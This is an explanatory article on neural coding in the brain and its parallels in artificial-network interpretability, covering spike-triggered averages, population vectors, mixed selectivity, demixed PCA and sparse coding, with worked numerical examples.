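If Barlow was right, the brain's own axes, its individual neurons, are already meaningful and don't need to be rotated. But he thought a percept is carried by a few of many "cardinal" cells active at once, rather than by a single "pontifical" cell at the top of the hierarchy. The better-known term "grandmother cell" comes from a comic story by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin about a surgeon who removes a patient's memory of his mother. Even in that story, as retold in Discover Magazine's *Can a Single Neuron Tell Halle Berry From Grandma Esther?*, the surgeon has to remove 18,000 cells.

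Later experiments could test part of the fourth dogma by stimulating chosen cells. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues used light to activate small groups of neurons in the part of the mouse cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. The mice could detect the activation of about 14 cells. A few neurons can therefore affect behaviour, as Barlow's theory requires. However, detecting that something happened is much easier than perceiving a particular thing, so the result does not show that any of those cells had its own meaning.

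### The spike-triggered average

Random stimuli reduce the guesswork about which shapes to try. The experimenter shows the cell a long series of random patterns, selects the pattern that preceded each spike, and averages these selected patterns to get the spike-triggered average.

To see what it measures, write each pattern as a vector x of pixel brightnesses, with 0 for medium grey. Suppose that the pixels vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1. A linear cell fires at the rate

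r(x) = b + w·x

where b is its baseline rate and w is its filter, a list of one weight per pixel. A pattern that evokes four spikes enters the average four times, so

spike-triggered average = (average of x × r(x)) / (average of r(x))

The denominator is b, since w·x averages to zero. In the numerator, the baseline contributes b times the average of x, which is also zero. The remaining term for pixel i is the average of xᵢ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). Products of different pixels average to zero and xᵢ² averages to 1, so this term equals wᵢ. The spike-triggered average is therefore w/b, which is the filter apart from its scale.

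A stimulus with two pixels, each either bright (1) or dark (−1), has four equally common patterns. The table shows the responses of two imaginary cells. The first is linear with the filter (1, −1), so its response is the first pixel minus the second. The second cell's response is the square of that difference.

| Left pixel | Right pixel | Linear cell: 2 + left − right | Squaring cell: (left − right)² |
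|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 spikes | 0 spikes |
| 1 | −1 | 4 spikes | 4 spikes |
| −1 | 1 | 0 spikes | 4 spikes |
| −1 | −1 | 2 spikes | 0 spikes |

The linear cell fires eight spikes. The average value of the left pixel before a spike is (2 + 4 − 0 − 2)/8 = 0.5, and that of the right pixel is (2 − 4 + 0 − 2)/8 = −0.5. The spike-triggered average, (0.5, −0.5), therefore has the shape of the filter. The squaring cell is just as selective as the linear one, but its spike-triggered average is zero, with (4 − 4)/8 = 0 for the left pixel and (−4 + 4)/8 = 0 for the right.

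The same happens for any cell that responds equally to a pattern and its negative, if both appear equally often, because x and −x cancel. Many complex cells respond nearly this way. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* explains that they respond to a grating of light and dark bars across a wide range of positions. Moving the grating by half a cycle swaps its light and dark bars, producing its negative.

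Real cells are not exactly linear, if only because they cannot fire fewer than zero spikes. Suppose the firing rate is g(w·x), where g is some curve, and the pixels are Gaussian. The cloud of patterns is then round, as in the discussion of rotation. Every pattern has a mirror image on the other side of the axis w, with the same w·x and therefore the same firing rate. The components perpendicular to w cancel in the average, which still points along w. Its length is proportional to the average slope of g. The average is therefore nonzero for a threshold curve, which slopes upwards, but zero for a squaring curve, because the slopes on its two sides cancel.

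Experimenters can still find a squaring cell's filter by looking at products of pixels. Left × right averages 0 over all four patterns in the table, but −1 over the squaring cell's spikes, so the patterns that precede spikes vary only along the axis (1, −1). Finding such axes amounts to principal component analysis of those patterns, so the rotation problem applies here too. A common model of a complex cell adds the squared outputs of two filters, u and v, which are perpendicular and have the same length. This sum depends only on the length of the stimulus's projection onto the plane of u and v, so any other perpendicular pair of that length in the plane gives the same rates. Experimenters can identify the plane from the recording, but not which two filters in it the cell might be combining.

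### How much of V1 was understood

In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that neuroscientists had characterised about 40% of the cells in V1, and that the best models explained 30–40% of the variance in those cells' responses to natural images. Multiplying the two gives 12–16%, and they concluded that researchers could claim to understand 10–20% of how V1 works under normal conditions.

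Their low figure for cells reflects biased sampling. An electrode detects large neurons with strong spikes more easily than small ones, and an experimenter listening for spikes may miss a quiet cell. Hubel and Wiesel noted this in 1959. Olshausen illustrates the effect in lecture slides with an exponential distribution of firing rates, in which most cells fire rarely and a few fire often. If the true average is one spike per second and the experimenter misses every cell below that rate, the recordings include only 37% of the population, and the recorded cells average two spikes per second.

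The choice of stimuli also introduces bias. Experimenters preferred spots, bars and gratings because they are easy to describe and control, and then described the cells in the same terms. But what surrounds a bar changes a V1 cell's response to it, so a model fitted to bars can fail on a photograph. This bias would not matter if the cells were linear, because the response to a photograph would then follow from the responses to its parts. Natural images cause difficulties too, because correlations between neighbouring pixels blur the spike-triggered average unless the analyst corrects for them.

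Olshausen and Field's percentage is rough, because it multiplies two uncertain numbers and treats explained variance as a measure of understanding. But a later survey by the Allen Institute also found many cells that fit the classical picture poorly. It recorded about 60,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, imaging many cells at once, so it was less likely to miss quiet ones. Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought* reports that fewer than 10% responded as the textbook model predicts. About two-thirds of the others responded reliably but in more specialised ways, and the remaining third did not respond reliably to any stimulus in the experiment. Mice rely less on vision than cats and monkeys do, so the proportions may differ in those animals.

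### Cells that fire for Jennifer Aniston

Striking evidence for Barlow's fourth dogma came from people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had placed electrodes deep in their brains to find the source of their seizures, and researchers could also use the electrodes to record from single cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. In a study published in 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues first showed each patient about 90 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. When a picture evoked a response, they tested the cells again with several more views of the same person or thing.

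The researchers recorded 993 units in eight patients, where a unit is either one neuron or a few that the electrode could not separate. Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average they responded to only about 3% of the pictures. Fifty-one of the 132 responded to different views of the same thing, usually a person. One fired for every picture of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and hardly at all for anyone else. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. A face and a line of text share no simple visual pattern, so this unit must have responded to something closer to the concept of the person.

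This does not show that there is one cell for each person. Patients can recognise thousands of people and things, and the experiment tested fewer than a hundred. Some cells responded to more than one person, and those people were usually connected. One cell fired for both Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who starred in the same television series.

The researchers found these cells easily, which is also evidence against a one-to-one code. If only one cell in a billion stood for Aniston, an electrode would almost never record from it. In 2006, Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated that a typical picture activates about 0.5% of the cells in the region, or roughly five million out of a billion. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, as they assumed, each cell would respond to about 50 to 150 of them. These estimates depend on how typical the pictures and recorded cells were, and the researchers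 had chosen many of the pictures because the patients knew them well. Still, the estimates fit Barlow's idea of a small active selection much better than the idea of a grandmother cell.

### Top examples in artificial networks

A common way to interpret a unit of an artificial network is to run the network on a large data set, sort the inputs by the unit's activation, and look for what the top few have in common. Another is to synthesise an image by starting from random noise, calculating how each pixel affects the activation, changing the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeating this many times.

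Synthesised images avoid the limits of a data set, but people find them harder to interpret. In 2020 Judy Borowski and colleagues showed volunteers images that strongly or weakly activated a unit and asked which of two other images would activate it more. The volunteers were right 92% of the time with natural examples and 82% of the time with synthesised ones. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) cites such results to justify using natural images.

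Natural examples can mislead as well. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues documented this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of a language model Google released in 2018. They collected the sentences that most activated a given unit in several data sets. The top sentences from one data set often shared an obvious theme, but those from another shared a different one. Suppose that a unit responds to both legal citations and quantities in recipes. In an archive of court judgments, its top ten examples would all be citations, and nothing in the list would suggest that the unit also responds to quantities. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion with combinations of units, so rotating the axes does not remove it. They recommended testing every interpretation on more than one data set.

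Later work judged explanations of neurons by how well they predicted activations, rather than by human impressions. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then predict the neuron's activations on other text from the explanation alone. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues found that even the most confident explanations from this project had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the network used the concepts named in the explanations.

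Klindt and colleagues asked whether individual units were the wrong things to interpret. They scored each direction in a layer's activation space by the average visual similarity among its five most activating images. In one early layer of an image network, directions they found by grouping similar activation vectors scored higher than the layer's 256 units. They found broadly the same result in three sets of recordings from the visual cortex. A score based on five images is open to Bolukbasi's objection, so they also tested less extreme images. With these, it was harder to predict which images would activate a unit or direction, but the directions remained more predictable than the units.

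### Monkey neurons described in words

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, argue that single neurons in the visual cortex are easier to interpret than many researchers have supposed. They studied areas V1 and V4 in macaque monkeys. *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1968) had reported simple and complex cells in V1 much like those of the cat. V4 is a later area whose neurons respond to curves, textures and colours and have no comparably simple mathematical description.

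No monkey can look at a million pictures while an electrode stays on one cell. Lad and colleagues therefore used "digital twins", networks trained to predict each neuron's responses from recordings made while monkeys viewed natural images. For each neuron, the method has four steps:

1. The twin predicts the response to 1.2 million photographs, and the program selects the 15 with the highest predictions. For neurons with enough baseline activity to suppress, it also selects the 15 with the lowest.
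2. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, writes a detailed caption for each selected photograph. It then summarises what the captions in each set have in common. One V4 neuron's summary describes a prominent, high-contrast feature resembling an eye.
3. An image generator, Imagen 4.0, makes new pictures from that description.
4. The program tries different rotations, sizes and positions for each new picture, and the twin predicts the neuron's response.

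The neuron passes if its best new picture scores above a chosen percentile of the photographs or, for suppression, below a chosen percentile. As a control, the researchers ran the same search for position and size on random photographs.

| Area and test | Neurons | Passed with pictures from the description | Passed with random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
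| V4, above the 99th percentile | 205 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, below the 5th percentile | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, above the 99th percentile | 438 | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, below the 5th percentile | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The large gaps between the last two columns show that the descriptions contain information about what the twins respond to. Lad and colleagues also checked whether neurons with similar activity had similar descriptions. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1, well above chance but far from perfect. Descriptions of suppression worked less well in V1, perhaps because exact angles and spacings are hard to specify in words.

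They suggest that earlier studies underestimated single neurons because testing only hundreds or thousands of stimuli may have missed the best ones. The V1 descriptions support the method because they mention the oriented edges that Hubel and Wiesel found. But this is weaker confirmation than a blind rediscovery, because the language model was asked about orientation, scale and contrast.

No monkey saw the generated pictures, so the test shows only how the twins respond. Lad and colleagues also kept only neurons that the twins predicted well, which were 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4. The 96.1% figure therefore excludes nearly half the V4 neurons, which may well be the hardest to describe. Most of the models involved were also trained on the same kinds of photograph, so the success rate may be lower on drawings or scientific images.

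The test also doesn't show that every picture which excites the neuron matches the description. Each description is based on 15 photographs, about one in 80,000, while the top 5% contains 60,000. Some of those could have nothing to do with eyes, just as a unit in BERT had other themes that its top sentences did not show. A more demanding test would take photographs at random from the whole range of responses and use the description to predict the neuron's response to each, as Bills and colleagues did with text.

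Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, tested how specific each unit is and got a very different result. They studied TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, as it processed records from a hospital emergency department. For every unit, they measured how strongly its activation depended on each of several hundred diagnostic codes, and what share of the total belonged to a single code. They then shuffled the patients' codes to estimate what would appear by chance. Fewer than 1% of the units were significantly specific to one code. This proportion depends on the list of codes and on a strict correction for the number of comparisons, so it is not directly comparable with the 96% for monkeys. But a neuron that responded strongly to eyes, wheels and flowers could pass the monkey test on its description of eyes alone, and would fail a test of specificity like this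 one.

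## Population codes and neurons that mix variables

The motor cortex, which sends movement commands to the spinal cord, does not fit Barlow's doctrine well. Most of its neurons that respond to arm movements change their firing during reaches in almost any direction. The activity of one such neuron is not enough to determine which way the arm is moving, but the activity of a few hundred together gives a good estimate. A representation carried by the joint activity of many neurons is called a population code.

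### The population vector

Apostolos Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner published the best-known example in 1986. A rhesus monkey held its hand on a button in front of its body, then reached for whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. The eight targets were 12.5 centimetres away, at roughly equal angles in three-dimensional space. The researchers recorded 282 neurons and compared each one's firing rate during the reaches with the equation

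rate = b + k cos θ

where b is the neuron's baseline rate and θ is the angle between the movement and the neuron's preferred direction. The rate peaks at b + k for a reach in the preferred direction and is lowest for a reach the opposite way. This is cosine tuning. The equation gave a statistically significant fit for 224 of the neurons, or 79%. Another 41 did not vary reliably with direction, and 17 varied in some other way.

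For one neuron, b and k were both about 17 spikes per second. It fired at about 35 spikes per second in its preferred direction and was nearly silent in the opposite one, but a reach 60 degrees off the preferred direction still produced 26. The firing rate is also ambiguous, because all directions at the same angle from the preferred one produce the same rate.

To combine the neurons, Georgopoulos and colleagues gave each one an arrow along its preferred direction, with a length equal to the change in its firing from baseline. They then added up the arrows. If Cᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in the preferred direction of neuron i, the population vector is

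P = (rate₁ − b₁)C₁ + (rate₂ − b₂)C₂ + …

A neuron that fires below its baseline has a negative weight, so its arrow points away from its preferred direction.

For movements in a plane, *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction* writes the angle θ as the difference between two compass-like directions. Four imaginary neurons are enough to show this. Each neuron has a baseline of 20 spikes per second and k = 10. The arm moves up and to the right, at 30 degrees to the horizontal.

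| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Change from baseline | Contribution (right, up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28.7 | 8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| Up | 25.0 | 5.0 | (0, 5.0) |
| Left | 11.3 | −8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| Down | 15.0 | −5.0 | (0, 5.0) |
| Sum | | | (17.3, 10.0) |

The sum points at 30 degrees, since 10/17.3 is the tangent of 30 degrees. With the 224 real neurons, the population vector was on average 15.8 degrees away from the direction of movement. With 12 neurons chosen at random, the error rose to about 30 degrees. A random guess would be off by 90 degrees on average.

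The sum is accurate only if the preferred directions are evenly spread. If the fourth neuron preferred right instead of down, the contributions would add up to (26, 5), which points at 11 degrees. The four rates would still determine the direction exactly, but extracting it would require different weights.

If neurons have cosine tuning and their preferred directions are evenly spread, the population vector has to point along the movement. Its accuracy therefore confirms that the tuning is regular, but is not separate evidence that the motor cortex represents direction or that any part of the brain adds up the neurons' individual vectors.

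### Todorov's muscles

Emanuel Todorov argued in 2000 that the same tuning would appear if the neurons simply controlled muscles. Many researchers had rejected that idea because firing in the motor cortex followed the hand's velocity, whereas a signal for force should follow its acceleration. Todorov pointed out that a muscle with constant activation pulls less as it gets shorter, and less still when it is shortening quickly, so the brain has to send extra activation to make up for both losses.

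In Todorov's model, each neuron adds to the activation of a group of muscles and has a preferred direction in which those muscles pull. With no external load, the population vector then equals

mass × acceleration + damping × velocity + stiffness × position

with position measured from the centre of the workspace. Todorov used approximate values for a human arm, which were 1 kilogram, 10 newton-seconds per metre and 50 newtons per metre. A smooth reach of 10 centimetres in half a second has a top speed of nearly 0.4 metres per second, so the damping term peaks at nearly 4 newtons. The acceleration term peaks at little more than 2. The position term grows steadily to 5 newtons by the end of the reach. All three lie along the line of the movement, so the population vector points along the reach and looks much like a velocity signal, even though the neurons have no job except to activate muscles.

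Todorov also tested the standard way of classifying these neurons, which assigned each one to the variable that best predicted its firing. He generated 290 artificial neurons whose rates depended on position, velocity and acceleration, with no separate signal for target direction. The analysis still labelled 43% of them as target-direction neurons, because target direction can predict a mixture of the three variables better than any of the three does alone. In real recordings, the figure had been 47%.

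Georgopoulos and James Ashe, who had done the original classification, replied that leaving out a disputed transformation of the firing rates reduced their figure only from 47% to 43%. Todorov answered that this did not address errors the method made with or without the transformation. On his artificial neurons, the analysis without it still produced 26% when the correct figure was zero. Daniel Moran and Schwartz objected to the muscle model, in which even an inactive muscle acts as a spring. Todorov repeated the disputed calculation using a much more detailed muscle model and got a similar result.

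Experiments that separate force from velocity provide better evidence. If a monkey moves a heavy object, the acceleration term grows, so the population vector should briefly reverse as the hand slows down. Earlier pendulum experiments had found such reversals, more often with heavier pendulums. But when monkeys had to wait before reaching, the population vector already pointed in the direction of the coming movement while the arm was still. Todorov could explain this only by assuming that the spinal cord blocks the signal until it is time to move.

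So the model shows that people can read a variable accurately from a population whose function is to control something else, provided the two are correlated, but it does not establish what the motor cortex encodes. The same caution applies to probes, the simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property of the text from a language model's activations.

### Why nonlinear mixing is useful

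In Todorov's model, each neuron adds up several variables. Neurons elsewhere in the brain often combine variables in less orderly ways. A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to combinations of several task variables. The selectivity is linear if each variable adds its own effect to the response, and nonlinear if the effect of one variable depends on another. Mixed selectivity describes what neurons respond to, while superposition, covered in the next section, is a hypothesis about how a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

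Exclusive-or is the simplest task that requires nonlinear mixing. Suppose an animal should press a lever when either a light or a tone is on, but not both. One neuron responds only to the light, another only to the tone, and a third fires only when both are on.

| Light | Tone | Light neuron | Tone neuron | Neuron for both | Light + tone − 2 × both | Press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
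| On | Off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Off | On | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| On | On | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

A linear readout adds up the firing rates with fixed weights and triggers a press if the total exceeds a threshold. It cannot solve the task with the first two neurons alone. With both signals off, the total is 0 and must not exceed the threshold, so the threshold is at least 0. Each signal alone must trigger a press, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds it, and the animal wrongly presses when both signals are on. Adding a neuron that responds to the sum of the light and tone signals would not help, because the readout can already compute that sum. Adding the neuron for both signals solves the problem, as the sixth column shows.

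On a graph of the first two neurons' rates, the four situations are the corners of a square. There are 16 ways to sort them into "press" and "don't press", and a straight line can produce all but two, exclusive-or and its opposite. The third neuron lifts one corner out of the plane of the square, so a flat surface can produce all 16.

### The monkeys' memory for two objects

In a 2013 study, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues looked for this advantage in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and working memory. They reanalysed recordings of 237 neurons from two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects, one after the other, from a set of four. After a delay, it did one of two tasks. In the recognition task, it saw another sequence and reported whether it matched the first. In the recall task, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the original two in the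 order they had appeared. There are 12 ordered pairs of objects, so the two tasks gave 24 conditions.

Many of the neurons responded to combinations of variables, such as a particular object shown first in the recall task. To find out how much information these combinations carried, the researchers altered the recorded responses so that each neuron's average rate was the same in both tasks. No neuron was then selective for the task by the usual test. A decoder could still identify the task from the whole population, and did better with more neurons. The same was true of the two objects.

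Two hypothetical neurons show how this is possible. In the recall task, the first neuron fires four spikes for object A and none for object B. In the recognition task, it fires two for either object. The second neuron fires two spikes for either object in recall, and four for A and none for B in recognition. Both neurons average two spikes in each task. But the pair of spike counts is different for each of the four combinations of task and object, so a decoder can identify the combination and, from it, the task. A single weighted sum of the two counts could not separate the tasks, because its average would also be the same in both.

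Rigotti and colleagues also estimated the dimensionality of the activity from the number of ways a linear readout could sort the conditions into two groups. There are about 16.8 million ways to sort 24 conditions, and a linear readout can produce all of them only if the activity has 24 dimensions, the maximum. Neurons that only added up separate effects would give at most eight dimensions: one for the overall average, one for the task, and three for each of the two objects. The estimate for the real neurons was close to 24.

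In the recall task, dimensionality was lower on trials where the monkeys made a mistake. The researchers could still decode the objects about as well as on correct trials, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten them, but the nonlinear part of the mixing had shrunk. This suggests that nonlinear mixing helps monkeys choose the right response, although a lapse of attention could also cause both the mistake and the change in activity.

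A later experiment on mice makes that explanation less likely. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* used a navigation task in which the correct turn was the exclusive-or of two visual cues. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, each neuron carried 86% less information about the correct turn on error trials than on correct ones. The mice completed both kinds of trial at a similar pace and seemed equally engaged. The experiment did not turn off the mixing, so the evidence is still correlational.

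Some prefrontal neurons respond to a single variable rather than a mix. In monkeys that compared two numbers, *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found some neurons that responded only to a number, only to its place in the order, or only to the decision, and others that responded to several of these.

### Demixed principal component analysis

When most neurons mix variables, researchers can look for combinations of neurons that separate the variables. Ordinary PCA is not designed for this because it ignores what the animal was doing. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) presents a version of PCA that uses the known conditions of the experiment.

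One of their examples used recordings from 832 prefrontal neurons in monkeys. The monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and reported which had the higher frequency. Six possible first frequencies and two decisions gave 12 conditions. The first six ordinary principal components explained 69% of the variance, but mixed frequency, decision and time. Two simpler methods that used the condition labels each gave one component for frequency and one for decision. Each method's pair of components explained only 22–23% of the variance, and the two components were still not completely separate.

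Demixed PCA starts by splitting each neuron's activity into averages. Suppose a neuron's average rates are as follows:

| | Left button | Right button |
|---|---|---|
| Low frequency | 10 | 14 |
| High frequency | 16 | 28 |

The overall average rate is 17. High frequency adds 5 and low frequency subtracts 5, while the right button adds 4 and the left subtracts 4. If these effects added, the rate for a high frequency and the right button would be 26. It is 28, so the remaining 2 is the interaction between the variables. The full method does this at every moment of the trial and also separates out changes over time that are the same in all conditions.

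For each part of the split, the method then looks for a few components that rebuild that part from the activity of all the neurons. If X is the full table of activity and X_φ is the part due to variable φ, it minimises

‖X_φ − F_φ D_φ X‖²

which is the sum of the squared errors. The decoder D_φ computes the components from the neurons, and the encoder F_φ turns them back into firing rates. In PCA, the same directions do both jobs. Here they can differ, and two neurons show why they need to. Suppose the first fires in proportion to frequency plus decision, and the second in proportion to decision alone. A change in frequency affects only the first neuron, so the encoder for frequency is (1, 0). But to read the frequency, we have to subtract the second neuron from the first, so the decoder is (1, −1).

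Kobak and colleagues compute each variable's components separately, so components for different variables need not be orthogonal. Some researchers make them orthogonal afterwards. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* did this with one component for an animal's goal and two for its position, by removing from the position components whatever they shared with the goal component. Removing the shared part from the goal component instead would have assigned it to position.

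The labels solve only part of the rotation problem. They separate the directions for frequency from those for decision, but if frequency has several components, any rotation among them fits equally well. Kobak and colleagues order these components by variance, as PCA does.

The method needs labeled conditions to average over. It also needs data from every relevant combination of the variables. Two variables gave 12 conditions here, but ten yes-or-no variables would give 1,024. The method can find only variables that the experimenter thought of. If the monkeys' neural activity also depended on how tired they were, that effect would end up in the noise or, if tiredness correlated with one of the labels, in the wrong component. People who study language models usually have no complete list of what the model represents.

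### Modules that single units do not show

Rigotti and colleagues recommended that neuroscientists pay more attention to mixed neurons and less to those that are easy to interpret. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues gave a similar warning about artificial networks. They measured how selective each unit of an image classifier was for one class of image, such as dogs, then removed units and recorded how much performance fell. A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much its removal hurt performance. They found that networks trained to memorise random labels depended more on individual units than networks that had learned to generalise.

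The experiment does not show that selective units are useless, because removing one may have little effect if another unit serves the same function. A unit with low selectivity for any one class could also be easy to interpret and important to the network. For example, a unit that responds to wheels could help it recognise cars, buses and bicycles.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, asked whether a network could have separate parts for separate functions even if its individual units are not specialized. Their test is double dissociation, which neurologists use on patients with brain damage. Removing part A should harm task A and spare task B, and removing part B should do the opposite. They looked for such parts in three ways. The strictest only sorts the units into groups, the next allows a rotation of the axes, and the loosest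 allows any invertible linear transformation within a limit on how much it distorts the space.

They trained small recurrent networks, which update their activations step by step, on 11 tasks from neuroscience. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used the softplus activation function, whose outputs are always positive, and others used tanh, whose outputs range from −1 to 1. The table gives the strength of the double dissociation between these two tasks, where 0 means none.

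| How the parts were defined | Positive outputs | Outputs from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of units, by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated axes | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Any allowed linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, even a search for the best grouping of units reached only 0.08. The units do not divide into separate parts for the two tasks, but a rotation reveals such parts. A rotation has more freedom than a grouping, so some improvement was likely. However, Saha and colleagues tested the parts on new data, and extra freedom alone does not explain why removing one part harms one task and mostly spares the other.

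They found the same order in a large image model, where they tried to separate a picture's content from its artistic style. They looked up each picture's nearest neighbours in the two parts of the activation space. With groups of units, neighbours in the "style" part shared the picture's style only 1.1 times as often as neighbours in the "content" part. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with a general linear transformation. Grammar and meaning separated in a similar way in language models. These tests are weaker than those on the recurrent networks because they involved comparing activations, not removing parts to see what the model could no longer do.

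The method also has the same limitation as demixed PCA. Saha and colleagues chose the two functions in advance and trained the transformation on labelled tasks or on matched examples, such as the same scene in two styles. The method can show that two known functions are separable, but it does not list the functions a network has.

### Firing rates cannot be negative

The tanh networks needed a rotation and the softplus networks did not, which fits a recent argument that the tuning of single neurons can be informative. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, studied codes that must carry certain information while keeping firing rates and connection strengths low. In the problems they considered, these costs depend only on how similar the population's responses are to one another, which a rotation does not change. However, many rotations are impossible because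 they would require negative firing rates. Without this constraint, every rotation of an optimal code would be just as good, and the tuning of a single neuron would mean little.

Suppose two neurons produce the pairs of rates (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Any rotation of these points makes one of the rates negative, so the code fixes the neurons' tuning except for which neuron is which. If the pairs are instead (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2), all the points are well inside the positive region, so we can rotate them by up to 26 degrees either way and get a different pair of tuning curves that is equally good.

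Dorrell and colleagues proved a condition of this kind for any number of neurons. It concerns the smallest convex shape that contains the population's responses to all situations, with each response treated as a point. The tuning is unique, apart from the order of the neurons, if this shape encloses an ellipsoid that is centred on the average rates and just touches each boundary where a neuron's rate is zero, and if the shape and the ellipsoid touch only in certain places. Roughly, this means that the neurons' tuning curves are different enough from one another. The researchers suspect, but have not proved, that the condition is also necessary.

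Dorrell and colleagues illustrated the condition with neurons that respond to an animal's location. Each place cell fires when the animal is in one area of a room. Two place cells satisfied the condition if their areas were separate, but not if the areas overlapped heavily. Grid cells fire at many points that form a regular lattice, and they come in groups with different spacings. Two cells from different groups satisfied the condition unless the frequency of one lattice was close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. They suggest that this is why the brain keeps lattices with different spacings in separate neurons instead of blending them.

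A neuron's tuning can be the only optimal one and still be hard to name, because it may mix several variables. A related theorem in the same paper gives the exact condition under which each neuron in an optimal code follows at most one underlying variable. The condition depends on how fully the variables' joint values fill a rectangle. If two variables rarely take extreme values together, the corners of the rectangle are nearly empty, and the best code may mix the two variables.

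Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that such constraints make single neurons useful evidence about how a brain solves a task. Their example is a version of exclusive-or with a third input that reveals the answer. If the third input differs greatly between the two answers, a small network with non-negative units learns to use it and needs only two units. If the difference is slight, the network uses four units, one for each combination of the other inputs. An observer can therefore tell from the units which method the network has learned. Whittington and Dorrell also note that place cells and grid cells look much alike in a PCA plot, although they concede that other analyses of the population would distinguish them. They describe their general thesis as "a long way from substantiated".

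The theorem on unique tuning also assumes that the code is optimal, which is hard to check in a brain and may not hold in a trained network. In artificial networks, the theorem applies most naturally to layers whose units output only zero or positive numbers. It gives no reason to interpret the individual units of a transformer's residual stream, where activations can be negative and the units' axes have no special status.

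## Sparse coding, from visual cortex to language models

Splitting residual stream activations into features therefore requires some other principle for choosing directions. Most researchers now use sparsity. They look for a dictionary of directions in which a few entries at a time can rebuild any activation vector. The method comes from research on vision, where in 1996 Olshausen and Field turned an idea close to Barlow's dogma of few active neurons into a quantity that a computer could minimise.

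### Learning a dictionary from photographs

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of patterns:

patch ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a pattern of light and dark pixels that stays the same for every patch, and each a is the strength of that pattern in one patch. Their program chose both to minimise

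(squared error of the rebuilt patch) + λ × (S(a₁) + S(a₂) + …)

where S is a penalty on activity and λ sets how much the penalty counts. They tried several penalties, including the absolute value |a| and log(1 + a²), with similar results. All of them favour a few large strengths over many small ones, just as minimising the sum of absolute loadings favours sparse axes in factor rotation.

The program alternated between two steps:

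1. Keep the patterns fixed and find the best strengths for each patch. No formula gives them directly, so the program adjusts them until the total cost almost stops falling. A good match with the patch raises a pattern's strength, and activity in overlapping patterns lowers it, so overlapping patterns compete.
2. Keep the strengths fixed and change each pattern slightly to reduce the remaining error, with larger changes for patterns that were more active. Olshausen and Field made one such update for every 100 patches.

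They also adjusted the length of each pattern during training. Otherwise the program could have lowered the penalty by doubling every pattern and halving every strength, without changing the rebuilt patch.

Olshausen and Field used ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. They filtered the photographs so that coarse detail would not dominate the error, then cut out patches of 16 by 16 pixels and learned 192 patterns from them. The patterns settled after about 400,000 patches. Most patterns covered only part of the patch, had one orientation and contained detail of roughly one size. Combining the patterns reproduced the patches with an error of 10% of the variance. The kurtosis of the patterns' strengths was 20, compared with 7 for the random patterns at the start.

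Olshausen and Field also applied PCA to the photographs, and to artificial images with the same average amount of coarse and fine detail but random phases, and therefore no edges. The components looked the same in both cases. This comparison with surrogate data shows that the PCA patterns contained no information about the edges in the photographs. Olshausen and Field tested the sparse method differently, on artificial images built from known sparse patterns, including overlapping ones, and it recovered those patterns from random starting points.

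### What the match with simple cells shows

Olshausen and Field mapped the learned units with small spots, much as Hubel and Wiesel had mapped real cells. The receptive fields resembled those of simple cells in V1. They were on average 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells, and responded to a 1.1-octave range of spatial frequencies, compared with about 1.5.

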